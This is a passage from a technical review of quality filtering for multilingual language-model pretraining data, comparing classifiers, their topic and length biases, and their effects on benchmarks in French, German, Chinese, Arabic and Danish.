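1. Count the distinct tokens *D* that remain after deduplication and rules, using the tokenizer of the planned model. Set *T* to the number of training tokens for this language alone.
2. Calculate *T* / (4*D*), the share of tokens at which the model would train for four epochs. For a budget of 119 billion tokens and the counts above, this is 4% in French, 28% in Danish and 23% in Arabic.
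3. If the result is below about 10%, repetition is not a constraint. Start with 10% or 15%, the rates with the most evidence behind them.
4. If it lies between 10% and 100%, use it as a first candidate and compare it with a looser filter and with no filter. A stricter rate is worth testing only if the classifier has already shown a clear gain in that language, and the runs with more than four epochs should also try a higher weight decay.
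5. If it exceeds 100%, even the whole corpus needs more than four epochs. Remove only the clearly bad text and look for more data. In the English experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, program code could fill up to half of the budget without lowering scores on language tasks.

A small test of filters should run for as many epochs as the final training run, or it will make strict filters look better than they are. Suppose a developer plans to train on 1 trillion tokens of Danish, which is about nine epochs of the unfiltered corpus or 93 epochs of a 10% selection. A 100-billion-token test using the full corpus would run for only about one epoch of the unfiltered text or nine of the selection. Drawing a random tenth of the documents before filtering restores the epoch counts of the final run. Mohri and colleagues scaled down their crawl in the same way, and unfiltered text kept its advantage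 as they enlarged the sample again.

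## What filtering removes and what it leaves

After choosing a cut-off, the next step for a developer is to look at the text on either side of it. Benchmark scores can't replace this, because the benchmarks used for small models mostly cover school knowledge and short reasoning problems. Filtering could remove most of the conversation or poetry from a corpus without lowering those scores.

### How to inspect a filtered corpus

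Turki and colleagues first look at the distribution of scores, which should be concentrated near zero with a flatter tail at the top. They then read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring documents, and those whose rank changes most between classifiers.

The highest- and lowest-scoring documents can expose a bad classifier, such as the cosine-similarity filter that ranked an advertisement for rubbish skips first, but they are less useful for judging a cut-off. When Messmer and colleagues scored 10,000 English documents, fastText ranked a garbled airline promotion last, the neural network an advertisement for personalised wedding gifts, and cosine similarity a list of flats for sale. Almost any filter would reject all three, so a developer learns more by having a fluent speaker read documents just above and just below the cut-off.

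Checking only a small sample of rejected text can lead a reader to underestimate how much good text a filter removes. If the reader finds nothing worth keeping in 50 rejected documents, the true share of good ones could still be about 6%. If the filter rejects 90% of the corpus, it would then be discarding more than half as many good documents as the total number it keeps.

To see how the whole mix has changed, a developer can take random samples from before and after filtering and sort them by length, website, topic, text type or dialect. For each group,

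share after / share before = retention rate within the group / overall retention rate.

Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all documents but only 3% of forum pages. If forum pages made up 8% of the corpus before filtering, they make up 2.4% afterwards.

Pages can be sorted by site using their web addresses, but sorting them by topic or text type requires a labelling model. Burchell and colleagues labelled HPLT 2.0 by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a recipe, a news report or a forum discussion. Their classifier distinguishes 25 registers in nine groups. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was 66% on 11 languages missing from its training data, so a small change in the mix of registers may only reflect labelling errors.

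*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label 18 properties of a document, including its type, commercial bias and the countries it concerns. The largest takes about 10 hours on an H100 chip to label a million documents, so labelling 100,000 documents from before filtering and 100,000 from after, to compare them, would take about two hours. The labels agree fairly well with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, but the main test did not compare them with human judgements. The team has published labels for more than three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages, including some from FineWeb2.

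### Long and short documents

Two filters that keep the same number of documents can leave very different amounts of text. The table shows the share of tokens that remained when Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of the documents.

| Scorer and example set | Chinese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, larger | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Network, smaller | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| fastText, larger | 14% | 10% | 6% |
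| fastText, smaller | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Cosine, larger | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| Cosine, smaller | 10% | 18% | 18% |

Dividing the share of tokens a filter keeps by the share of documents it keeps gives the average length of the selected documents relative to the corpus average. In French, this ratio ranges from about 0.6 for one fastText filter to 1.8 for one of the cosine-similarity filters. These ratios are approximate because the token counts probably include rehydrated copies.

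A method's length bias can vary by language. FastText selected short documents in German but long ones in Chinese, so a developer has to measure the bias again for each language. The network and cosine similarity use only the first 512 tokens of a document, so they can't directly detect how far it continues beyond that. Any length preference among longer documents must come from how those documents tend to begin.

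Document length does not explain which filters work best. Cosine similarity kept the most French text, but models trained on that text did no better than those trained on fastText's much smaller selections. Messmer and colleagues tested whether a looser cut-off helps filters that select short documents. It helped the network trained on the smaller example set, but results for fastText and cosine similarity were mixed.

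### Mixing unfiltered text back in

If strict filtering removed too much variety, restoring a little of the original corpus might improve the model. Messmer and colleagues tested this in Chinese, French and German. The table gives the average ranks over both token budgets (lower is better).

| Filter | No unfiltered text | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, larger set | 5.16 | 5.09 | 5.40 |
| fastText, larger set | 7.51 | 8.66 | 7.17 |

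If all six mixtures were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 places. The network's results are therefore indistinguishable. FastText did worse with 5% and slightly better with 10%, but this is more likely to be noise than a real effect.

The experiment supports the claim that a small random addition of unfiltered text does not raise these benchmark scores. This is narrower than Messmer and colleagues' conclusion that their selection already retains enough diversity. The addition also restores very little of any one kind of text. If conversation made up 8% of the unfiltered corpus, a 5% addition would bring back conversation equal to only 0.4% of the training tokens. A better test of whether the filter had removed something useful would be to add back a larger amount of one chosen text type and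 test the model on tasks that need it.

### Topics, style and whose writing scores well

The clearest evidence of how filtering changes the mix of topics comes from English. According to Idahl and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu filter increased the share of pages on education, history and science and removed pages on entertainment, business and travel. This shift is partly what a filter for educational value should produce, but it becomes a problem when developers treat the filtered text as a general-purpose corpus.

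The filter also removes useful pages that aren't teaching material. When Aynetdinov and colleagues read samples from FineWeb-Edu before designing their German filters, they found that most low-scoring documents had real faults, but a noticeable number contained useful information. This is partly why they built a separate classifier for information value, meant to keep technical reports, news articles and specialist documentation.

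In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked whose writing a filter keeps. They rebuilt the classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3, using books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit as good examples and random crawled pages as ordinary ones. They then used it to score 910,000 student articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, each of which they could link to census data.

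The school articles scored lower than professional news. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas also had higher average scores, but each effect was small. Scores were one point higher for each doubling of local house prices or each 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree, and about 7 points lower in an entirely rural county than in an entirely urban one. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter did have a social bias, but it was much weaker than its bias toward certain topics.

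Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower than ordinary fan fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more. Answers to a question about advertising scored much higher than answers to one about travelling in a group, which tended to be personal stories.

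These results are for one older English filter. The classifiers behind FineWeb2-HQ were trained on exam questions and instructions instead of news and books, so their biases probably differ. Researchers could use the same method in other languages, for example by scoring local newspapers from different regions of Germany or the Arab world.

### Which text types help a model

Removing a kind of text affects a model only if the model would have learned something from it. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, measured this by training English models with 1.71 billion parameters on single registers from HPLT 2.0, for up to 100 billion tokens each. They used a version of the dataset without the project's quality rules, because those rules might have affected some registers more than others.

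Among the main registers, or text types, models trained on descriptions, how-to pages and opinion pieces did best, and those trained on song lyrics, machine-translated text and advertising did worst. News did surprisingly badly. Myntti and colleagues note that the news result conflicts with a study of Norwegian models, which is a good reason to test the ranking before applying it to other languages. Models trained on a single register mostly did worse than those trained on the full mixture, but models trained on pages that were both instructive and informational did better.

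The researchers then combined registers in equal parts. They started with instructive-informational pages, how-to pages and descriptions, and added one more type at a time:

- Opinion raised the average score considerably.
- Narrative text, which includes news and blogs, lowered it slightly.
- Forum discussion and then spoken text, such as interviews, lowered it further.

The two best combinations, one adding opinion and the other adding opinion and narrative, beat FineWeb. The drop after adding discussion does not prove that discussion is harmful, because each addition also reduced the share of the stronger registers. The nine benchmarks also did not test conversation or poetry.

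The result for opinion is the most relevant to quality filtering because opinion writers often use the first person, which lowered a text's score in the GPT-3 filter. If current classifiers have a similar bias, they may remove text that would raise scores on the benchmarks developers use to judge those classifiers. Nobody has shown this for the multilingual filters described here.

*Organize the Web* (2025) tests whether rebalancing the training data can make up for a filter's biases. It labels English pages by topic and format, searches for proportions that would suit MMLU and HellaSwag, and trains models with about 1 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

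| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Rebalanced | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, rebalanced | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |

Rebalancing alone raised the average by 3.0 points, about as much as the quality filter. Together they raised it by 4.6 points, less than the 5.6-point sum of their separate gains. Part of the filter's benefit may therefore come from changing the mix of topics and formats, although the one-point difference could also be noise.

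The filter lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.5 points. Rebalancing more than reversed that loss, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. This suggests that the filter made the mix worse for HellaSwag but left enough suitable text to correct it. Because the researchers chose the proportions with these two benchmarks in mind, a developer should expect smaller gains on other tasks. The register labels in HPLT would allow a similar experiment in other languages.

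### Quality or resemblance

Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting the classifier's good examples. To find out why, they sorted one set of these examples into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the top group and made them much worse for the bottom group. The classifier gives low scores to good examples that look like ordinary web text, so in effect it filters those out too. The discarded examples seem to have been the less useful ones. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of the set improved its score on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning it on the whole set did not.

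They then tested whether filtered text could be better than the good examples used to select it. They selected the top 20% of a web corpus using a set of instructions and answers as the good examples, then used that selection as the good examples for selecting the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the first selection had an accuracy of 50.1%, and one trained on the second had 53.8%. However, the second selection was also much stricter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new examples.

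They also argue more broadly that such classifiers mostly fit the training text to the benchmarks. Their evidence comes from English models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, tested mostly on the easier half of ARC. A classifier that happened to suit ARC would appear effective in most of these experiments, regardless of its effect on a model's other abilities.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style more directly. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average grade from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and grades from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. With a FineWeb-Edu cut-off of 3, the rewriting moved about 6% of the pages from rejected to accepted, a large change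 for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. In a second sample, divided into 26 topics, average grades rose in every topic.

The classifiers clearly respond to presentation, which may be appropriate because rewriting may produce better training text by removing menus and advertisements or putting a muddled explanation in order. Some developers rewrite web pages for this purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the two versions, so they did not test whether the higher grades were deserved.

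Students also graded 100 of the pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A uniform shift in scores also wouldn't change which pages a percentile cut-off keeps.

A text's resemblance to good examples can be a poor measure of its quality, even when the text comes from the same source as the examples. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter for Somali, a language with no labelled quality data. Its developers collected every distinct run of five characters from the 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles with at least 200 words. The filter scores each document by the share of its distinct five-character runs that appear in this collection, then drops the lowest-scoring 15%.

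The filter removed 20.6% of the Wikipedia documents, 18.2% of those from HPLT and only 5.8% of those from CC100, an older web corpus. Any article used to build the collection gets a perfect score automatically, so the rejected Wikipedia documents must be almost entirely shorter articles. Short articles full of foreign names would score badly, but the figures do not establish that this caused the rejections. Breaking down rejections by source takes almost no compute and can reveal this kind of problem before training.

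### Measured and suspected losses

The evidence that filtering causes a loss is strongest for fiction and other literary writing. Gururangan and colleagues found that poetry and drama receive low scores, and MuRating reports that its multilingual classifier performs poorly on creative text. Trained models also provide some evidence. In the German experiments, models trained on text chosen by the educational filter were worse at predicting the last word of passages from novels than models trained with two other filters. This result shows a disadvantage of choosing one filter over another, and it comes from single runs.

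The evidence on whether filters remove conversational text is mixed. The GPT-3 filter penalised the first and second person, but DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned from Reddit explanations. In the English sample that Messmer and colleagues scored, fastText gave its highest score to a forum thread about a logic problem, typed without capital letters. A filter may therefore keep questions and explanations while removing small talk, and counting all forum pages together would hide the difference. None of these experiments tested models' conversational ability before and after filtering, so it is unknown whether removing small talk makes it worse.

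Quality filters may remove local news because much of it is short, dated and of interest to few people. The closest measurement of this effect is the low scores given to US school newspapers. A model trained without local news will know less about the places that news covers. General benchmarks have few questions that would reveal this gap, and even tests of regional knowledge rely mainly on exam questions.

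The loss of dialects is only suspected. Most exam questions and translated instructions use a standard form of the language, so a classifier trained on them may give dialect low scores. Language identification could also cause part of the loss earlier, by assigning dialect pages to another language. To separate these two causes, native speakers could label a few hundred pages on the same subjects in, for example, Egyptian Arabic and standard Arabic. Running both sets through the pipeline would show how many pages of each kind remain after each step.

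## Which benchmarks rise and which fall

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at one kind of task. Messmer and colleagues published 51 individual benchmark results for their 119-billion-token runs in five languages. With their best classifier, 41 scores were higher than without it, eight were lower and two were the same.

### What the tests ask

The benchmarks fall into five rough groups. The questions below are invented examples.

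| Skill | Example | Score from guessing | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and exam knowledge | Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? (four answers) | 25% | MMLU, CMMLU, ARC |
| Common sense | "He put the cake in the oven and ..." (four endings) | 25% on most, 20% on X-CSQA, 50% on PIQA | HellaSwag, X-CODAH, X-CSQA, PIQA |
| Inference between sentences | "The shop shuts at six." Does this support or contradict "You can buy bread there at nine in the evening", or neither? | 33% | XNLI, OCNLI |
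| Reading comprehension | A passage about a bridge, then "When did it open?" | 25% with four answers, near 0 if the model writes its own | Belebele; FQuAD, MLQA |
| Recall of facts | Who wrote *Don Quixote*? (no passage, no options) | near 0 | Mintaka, TriviaQA |

When the model writes its own answer, the score usually measures how many words it shares with the correct one.

Benchmarks with nearly the same name can have different guessing levels. For models trained on unfiltered Arabic text, Turki and colleagues report 33% on XNLI, which is no better than guessing, while Messmer and colleagues report 70% on a revised version, XNLI 2.0. The gap is so large that XNLI 2.0 probably offers only two answers, which would raise the guessing level to 50%.

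Messmer and colleagues report that a model trained on filtered text can match the unfiltered model's final MMLU score after only 15% of the training tokens. In French, that final score was 27.1%, only about two points above guessing. The filtered French model finished at 29.0%, which nearly doubles the margin over guessing but is still low.

### Results in five languages

Each cell gives the percentage score without the best classifier, followed by the score with it. Changes should be smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filters were looser.

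| Test | Chinese | French | German | Arabic | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU or a local equivalent | 30.1 → 33.1 | 27.1 → 29.0 | 27.2 → 29.4 | 38.9 → 40.1 | – |
| ARC (easy half in Arabic, hard half elsewhere) | – | 28.5 → 31.8 | 26.8 → 27.6 | 41.2 → 43.3 | 25.6 → 26.5 |
| HellaSwag | 35.1 → 37.9 | 51.8 → 53.8 | 44.7 → 46.4 | 42.5 → 42.7 | 47.5 → 48.5 |
| X-CODAH | 29.7 → 30.3 | 26.3 → 26.7 | 34.7 → 33.7 | 26.3 → 26.0 | – |
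| X-CSQA | 25.1 → 27.4 | 28.7 → 27.4 | 27.9 → 29.8 | 29.0 → 27.4 | – |
| XNLI 2.0 (OCNLI in Chinese) | 54.2 → 54.7 | 71.8 → 74.0 | 68.9 → 66.2 | 70.1 → 65.7 | – |
| Belebele | 30.6 → 33.0 | 34.4 → 35.3 | 35.4 → 36.1 | 33.1 → 34.6 | 32.9 → 32.9 |
| Written answers about a passage (CMRC, FQuAD, MLQA) | 19.5 → 22.2 | 24.0 → 28.0 | – | 19.0 → 23.9 | – |
| Mintaka | – | 7.1 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 5.8 | – | – |

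Sorting all 51 results into the five groups gives a clearer picture.

| Skill | Results | Higher | Lower | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and exam knowledge | 13 | 12 | 1 | +1.6 |
| Common sense | 18 | 13 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 14 | 13 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Recall of facts | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 |

The gain in exam knowledge is unsurprising because the classifier's good examples included exam questions. Reading comprehension scores rose by as much. Scores rose by an average of 2.8 points on the six tests where the model writes its own answer, and by 1.0 on the eight multiple-choice tests. One possible reason is that the good examples also included many instructions with answers. A model trained on similar web pages may learn to give a short answer and stop, which improves scores on the written-answer tests,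 as understanding does.

Among the common-sense benchmarks, HellaSwag scores rose in all five languages, while X-CODAH scores hardly changed. The X-CODAH scores are consistent with a test of only 300 questions. If the test is that small, each of the four changes in its scores is a difference of one to three questions.

### Which changes recur

All the results for one language come from the same two models, so one unusual run can affect several rows. We can check the French results against two more pairs of models that Messmer and colleagues trained on data including French. For one pair, they removed documents that matched benchmark questions, to test whether leaked questions had affected the results. They trained the other pair on all five languages together, with the same amount of French as before. The table gives the change from filtering in each pair, in points.

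| French test | Original pair | Matching documents removed | Five languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +3.3 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| XNLI 2.0 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| HellaSwag | +2.0 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| MMLU | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| X-CODAH | +0.3 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| FQuAD | +4.0 | −2.7 | +7.5 |
| Belebele | +0.9 | −3.8 | +1.6 |
| X-CSQA | −1.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Mintaka | −2.7 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

The first five tests improved every time, and the gains on ARC, XNLI, HellaSwag and MMLU were of similar size. The other four rose in some comparisons and fell in others. On FQuAD, the two unfiltered single-language models scored 24.0% and 28.9%, although their training data was almost identical. A four-point gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that filtering helps, and the fall on Mintaka is likewise weak evidence that filtering makes a model worse at recalling facts.

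The German and Arabic falls on XNLI look more serious because all six filters that Messmer and colleagues tried gave lower scores than the unfiltered text in both languages. In French, all six gave higher scores. But the six comparisons in each language share one unfiltered model, so a single lucky or unlucky run of that model could produce this pattern. In the models trained on five languages, filtering raised the German score slightly, from 63.4% to 64.2%, while the Arabic score still fell, from 73.4% to 70.8%. There is therefore some evidence of a loss in Arabic and very little in German. The four results are too mixed to support the claim that filtering harms natural language inference in general.

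### Different definitions of quality in English

English is the best language for comparing definitions of quality because it already has several filtered corpora. Messmer and colleagues filtered FineWeb with their own classifier and compared the result with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens from each corpus. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Unfiltered FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | Messmer and colleagues |
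|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy half | 58.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| ARC, hard half | 30.1 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.6 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 38.5 | 37.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HellaSwag | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| WinoGrande | 55.5 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
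| Plain average | 43.1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and the filter by Messmer and colleagues each raised the average score by about three points over unfiltered FineWeb, but they gained on different tests. Messmer and colleagues conclude from their method's average rank, the best of the three (1.83, against 2.39 for DCLM-Baseline and 2.44 for FineWeb-Edu), that it outperforms the others, though the average scores don't support this.

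FineWeb-Edu scores highest on the four tests closest to school science and exams. It scores lowest on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks. An educational filter probably discards many of the household and hobby pages that would help with these two tests. Neither loss is much larger than the sampling error, but the HellaSwag loss also appeared in the *Organize the Web* experiments.

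DCLM-Baseline's lead on TriviaQA may not come from better filtering. When Messmer and colleagues removed the few documents that matched a benchmark from their own filtered corpus, the TriviaQA score fell from 8.2% to 3.8%. Either those documents contained answers or the score is very unstable, and either problem could also affect DCLM-Baseline's result. DCLM-Baseline also draws on a different selection of crawled pages, which may explain part of the difference.

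The 21-language models in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* can be used to check this pattern. The table shows their accuracy on individual tests, in percent.

| Test | No classifier | Examples, one classifier per language | Examples, pooled classifier | FineWeb-Edu scores | DCLM-Baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, English | 38.8 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
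| ARC, other languages | 25.9 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Global-MMLU | 27.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
| OpenBookQA, English | 31.8 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| HellaSwag, English | 54.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| HellaSwag, other languages | 38.9 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| XNLI | 40.9 | 42.1 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 41.4 |
| XWinograd | 60.5 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

Filtering by educational score again gave the best results on ARC and almost no gain on English HellaSwag. Sabolčec and colleagues trained six models with different versions of the educational classifier, so this doesn't depend on a single run. All six scored higher than the models trained with either example-based filter on English ARC (47.7% to 49.0%) and lower than both on English HellaSwag (52.8% to 54.7%). The lowest HellaSwag score came from using the classifier trained only on English pages, and it was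 below the score with no classifier.

The loss on HellaSwag did not occur in the other languages, where all six filtered versions scored at least 40.0%, compared with 38.9% for unfiltered text. The unfiltered text in those languages may contain more worthless pages than English FineWeb, so that any reasonable filter helps. The gap between educational and example-based filters was also smaller outside English.

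The DCLM-Baseline column should be read with more caution, because its scores also depend on the encoder behind the classifier. Replacing that encoder raised English HellaSwag from 54.5% to 56.5% and English ARC from 45.5% to 48.0%, changes large enough to make it hard to say which tests DCLM-Baseline's definition of quality favours.

### A disagreement over French HellaSwag

French HellaSwag rises after filtering in some studies and falls in another. The Messmer and Turki studies come from the same group at EPFL, so an Apple study, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, is a useful outside check. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the English examples used to build DCLM-Baseline, then used it to select the top 10% of web text in French, German and Chinese. They also trained a French model on the released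 FineWeb2-HQ. Scores are in percent.

| Study | Filter | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messmer and colleagues | their own classifier | 51.8 | 53.8 |
| Turki and colleagues | the same recipe, four runs | 48.8 | 47.5 to 47.7 |
| Turki and colleagues | pooled classifier, 10% kept | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Turki and colleagues | pooled classifier, 15% kept | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| Seto and colleagues | released FineWeb2-HQ | 48.6 | 49.9 |
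| Seto and colleagues | classifier trained on English examples | 48.6 | 52.6 |

Sampling error in the questions probably doesn't explain the fall that Turki and colleagues found. Their four filtered models differed in the classifier's examples and the training seed, yet scored within 0.3 points of one another. But all four were compared with the same unfiltered model, and if that training run turned out well by chance, every filtered model would look worse.

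The training settings are another possible explanation. Turki and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00015, less than a fifth of Messmer and colleagues' 0.0008, and a different optimizer, architecture and tokenizer. Wang and colleagues showed that changing the learning rate alone can reverse the order of two datasets. But Turki and colleagues used these same settings in Spanish, where the same recipe raised HellaSwag from 50.1% to 52.6%, so the settings could be the explanation only if their effect differs by language.

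HellaSwag also seems unusually sensitive to which text is selected. In the French experiments by Messmer and colleagues, using the smaller set of good examples instead of the larger one lowered the score from 53.8% to 49.9%, below the unfiltered 51.8%. Turki and colleagues raised the score by 1.8 points by keeping 15% of the documents instead of 10%. Most likely, then, the FineWeb2-HQ recipe gives a small gain on French HellaSwag at best, and differences between runs determine whether it shows. Other filters do better on this test, including the classifier that Seto and colleagues trained without any French examples.

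That classifier raised French scores on all six tests that Seto and colleagues call Core: both halves of ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and SciQ (science questions). The French average rose from 51.6% to 54.2%, and the model trained on filtered text reached the final score of the one trained on unfiltered text after about a fifth of the training. The German average rose from 49.8% to 52.5%, though scores rose 8.4 points on the easy half of ARC and fell half a point on SciQ.

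### Translated and native tests

Outside English, all the Core tests are translations, as are most of the tests that researchers use for small models. A translated test may favour text that covers the same subjects as the English original, or text that is itself translated.

The clearest evidence of this comes from Seto and colleagues, who trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens, half in English from FineWeb-Edu and half in French. The French half was web text from FineWeb2, web text from the more lightly filtered RedPajama2, or a machine translation of FineWeb-Edu. The table gives French scores in percent.

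| French training text | Core | MMLU | FrenchBench | Regional questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama2 | 52.2 | 29.4 | 60.2 | 32.0 |
| RedPajama2, filtered | 53.4 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 32.9 |
| FineWeb2 | 53.7 | 29.6 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| FineWeb2, filtered | 55.5 | 30.2 | 61.7 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu translated into French | 54.2 | 31.1 | 54.5 | 29.6 |

Training on the translated educational text gave the best score on MMLU, a translated test, and the worst on regional questions, which people wrote directly in French. A developer who looked only at MMLU would choose the translated text.

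The largest gap is on FrenchBench, where filtered FineWeb2 leads by 7.2 points. This score combines translated versions of ARC and HellaSwag with tests of French grammar and vocabulary. If models trained on the two kinds of text scored equally on the translated half, the gap on grammar and vocabulary would be about 14 points. Machine-translated text may be a poor source of natural French, giving a model few chances to learn idioms with no English equivalent.

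The gap on regional questions is less certain. The score averages two small tests, one of which, Include, has about 420 questions in French, so a difference of 3.3 points could be partly luck. The gap is more believable because all four selections of French web text scored higher than the translated text, and because TransWebLLM, a public model from the developers of the translated corpus, scored almost the same as the translated-text model, with 29.6% on regional questions and 53.0% on FrenchBench.

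The evidence from Chinese is similar. Seto and colleagues trained models on Chinese educational pages and on FineWeb-Edu translated into Chinese, then tested them on CMMLU, an exam benchmark written in Chinese. The models trained on the original Chinese pages scored higher. However, the two corpora come from different sources, so translation is not the only difference between them.

Translation also preserves the strengths and weaknesses of an educational filter. Models trained only on French scored 53.3% on ARC-Easy with translated FineWeb-Edu text, compared with 43.3% with unfiltered FineWeb2. On PIQA, they scored 63.2% with the translated text and 67.9% with the unfiltered text. Filtered French web text raised both scores over the unfiltered text, to 48.9% on ARC-Easy and 68.8% on PIQA.

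Training on text translated from English raises MMLU scores partly because of the subjects MMLU covers. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Global MMLU* that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally specific knowledge, mostly of Western concepts. Of the questions that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. These subjects stay the same when the questions are translated into French or Arabic, and pages translated from English are more likely to cover them than pages originally written in those languages. Wording may matter too, because machine-translated tests use phrasing similar to that of machine-translated training text.

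Include (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, *INCLUDE*, 2024) avoids both problems because its questions come from local exams. A French question may concern French traffic law or regional history, which an English web page would seldom explain. But Messmer and colleagues and Turki and colleagues both used Include among the good examples for their classifiers, so their filters may have an advantage on it. Seto and colleagues did not, and their filter raised the regional score by 1.3 points on FineWeb2 and 0.9 on RedPajama2. Both gains are small enough to be noise.

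The gains from filtering web text in its own language also appear on tests that were not translated. Of the 13 exam results that Messmer and colleagues report, six come from tests written in Chinese or Arabic and seven from translations. Filtering raised scores by an average of 1.4 points on the original tests and 1.7 on the translated ones. The comparison is rough because the languages differ between the groups, but if filtering only taught models about American schools, it would have helped much less on Chinese exams.

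German and Danish have no such check, because all 11 tests Messmer and colleagues used in those languages are translations. Include has only 139 German questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. To test whether a German filter keeps knowledge of Germany, a developer would need a much larger set of questions written in German. Local school or vocational exams are the most obvious source.

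## One model for several languages, and larger models

Most of the experiments so far trained a separate model for each language, which makes a filter's effect easier to see. Developers more often want one model for many languages, because it takes less memory than several separate ones. But it may do worse in each language than a model trained on that language alone, a loss known as the curse of multilinguality. Some recent studies attribute part of this loss to low-quality text, in which case filtering should reduce it.

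### The curse in very small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 models to measure the effect in 252 languages. They trained each multilingual model on the same main-language text as a single-language model (between 1 million and 1 billion tokens), plus up to 1 billion tokens split equally among ten other languages. Both models used the same tokenizer for the main language, so a shared tokenizer that handles that language badly can't explain the results.

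Each result is the amount of text a single-language model of the same size would need to predict the main language equally well. For languages with only 1 million tokens, adding similar languages was worth up to 33% more text, and adding dissimilar ones up to 22%. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages was like losing 63% of the original text. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than that figure suggests, because a model learns less and less from each additional token, so a small loss of accuracy can correspond to a large amount of text.

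These figures are for the largest models, with about 45 million parameters. In the smallest, with about 9 million, the drop in performance was equivalent to removing 88% of the text. Chang and colleagues therefore suspect that the models ran out of capacity. They did not vary the quality of the text, and their models were less than a twentieth the size of most models in the filtering studies.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives two likely causes for the curse of multilinguality: limited model capacity, and data mixtures that give too much influence to languages with poorer text. Quality filtering can help only with the second cause.

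### Separating language from quality

Seto and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in models with 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained three models on mC4, an older web corpus with little filtering, for 200,000 steps (about 210 billion tokens): one on English, one on French, and one on an equal mix of the two. On the English Core tests, the bilingual model scored 53.5% and the English model scored 56.3%. In French, the bilingual model scored 49.6%, slightly above the French model's 49.0%. Models trained on English and German showed nearly the same pattern.

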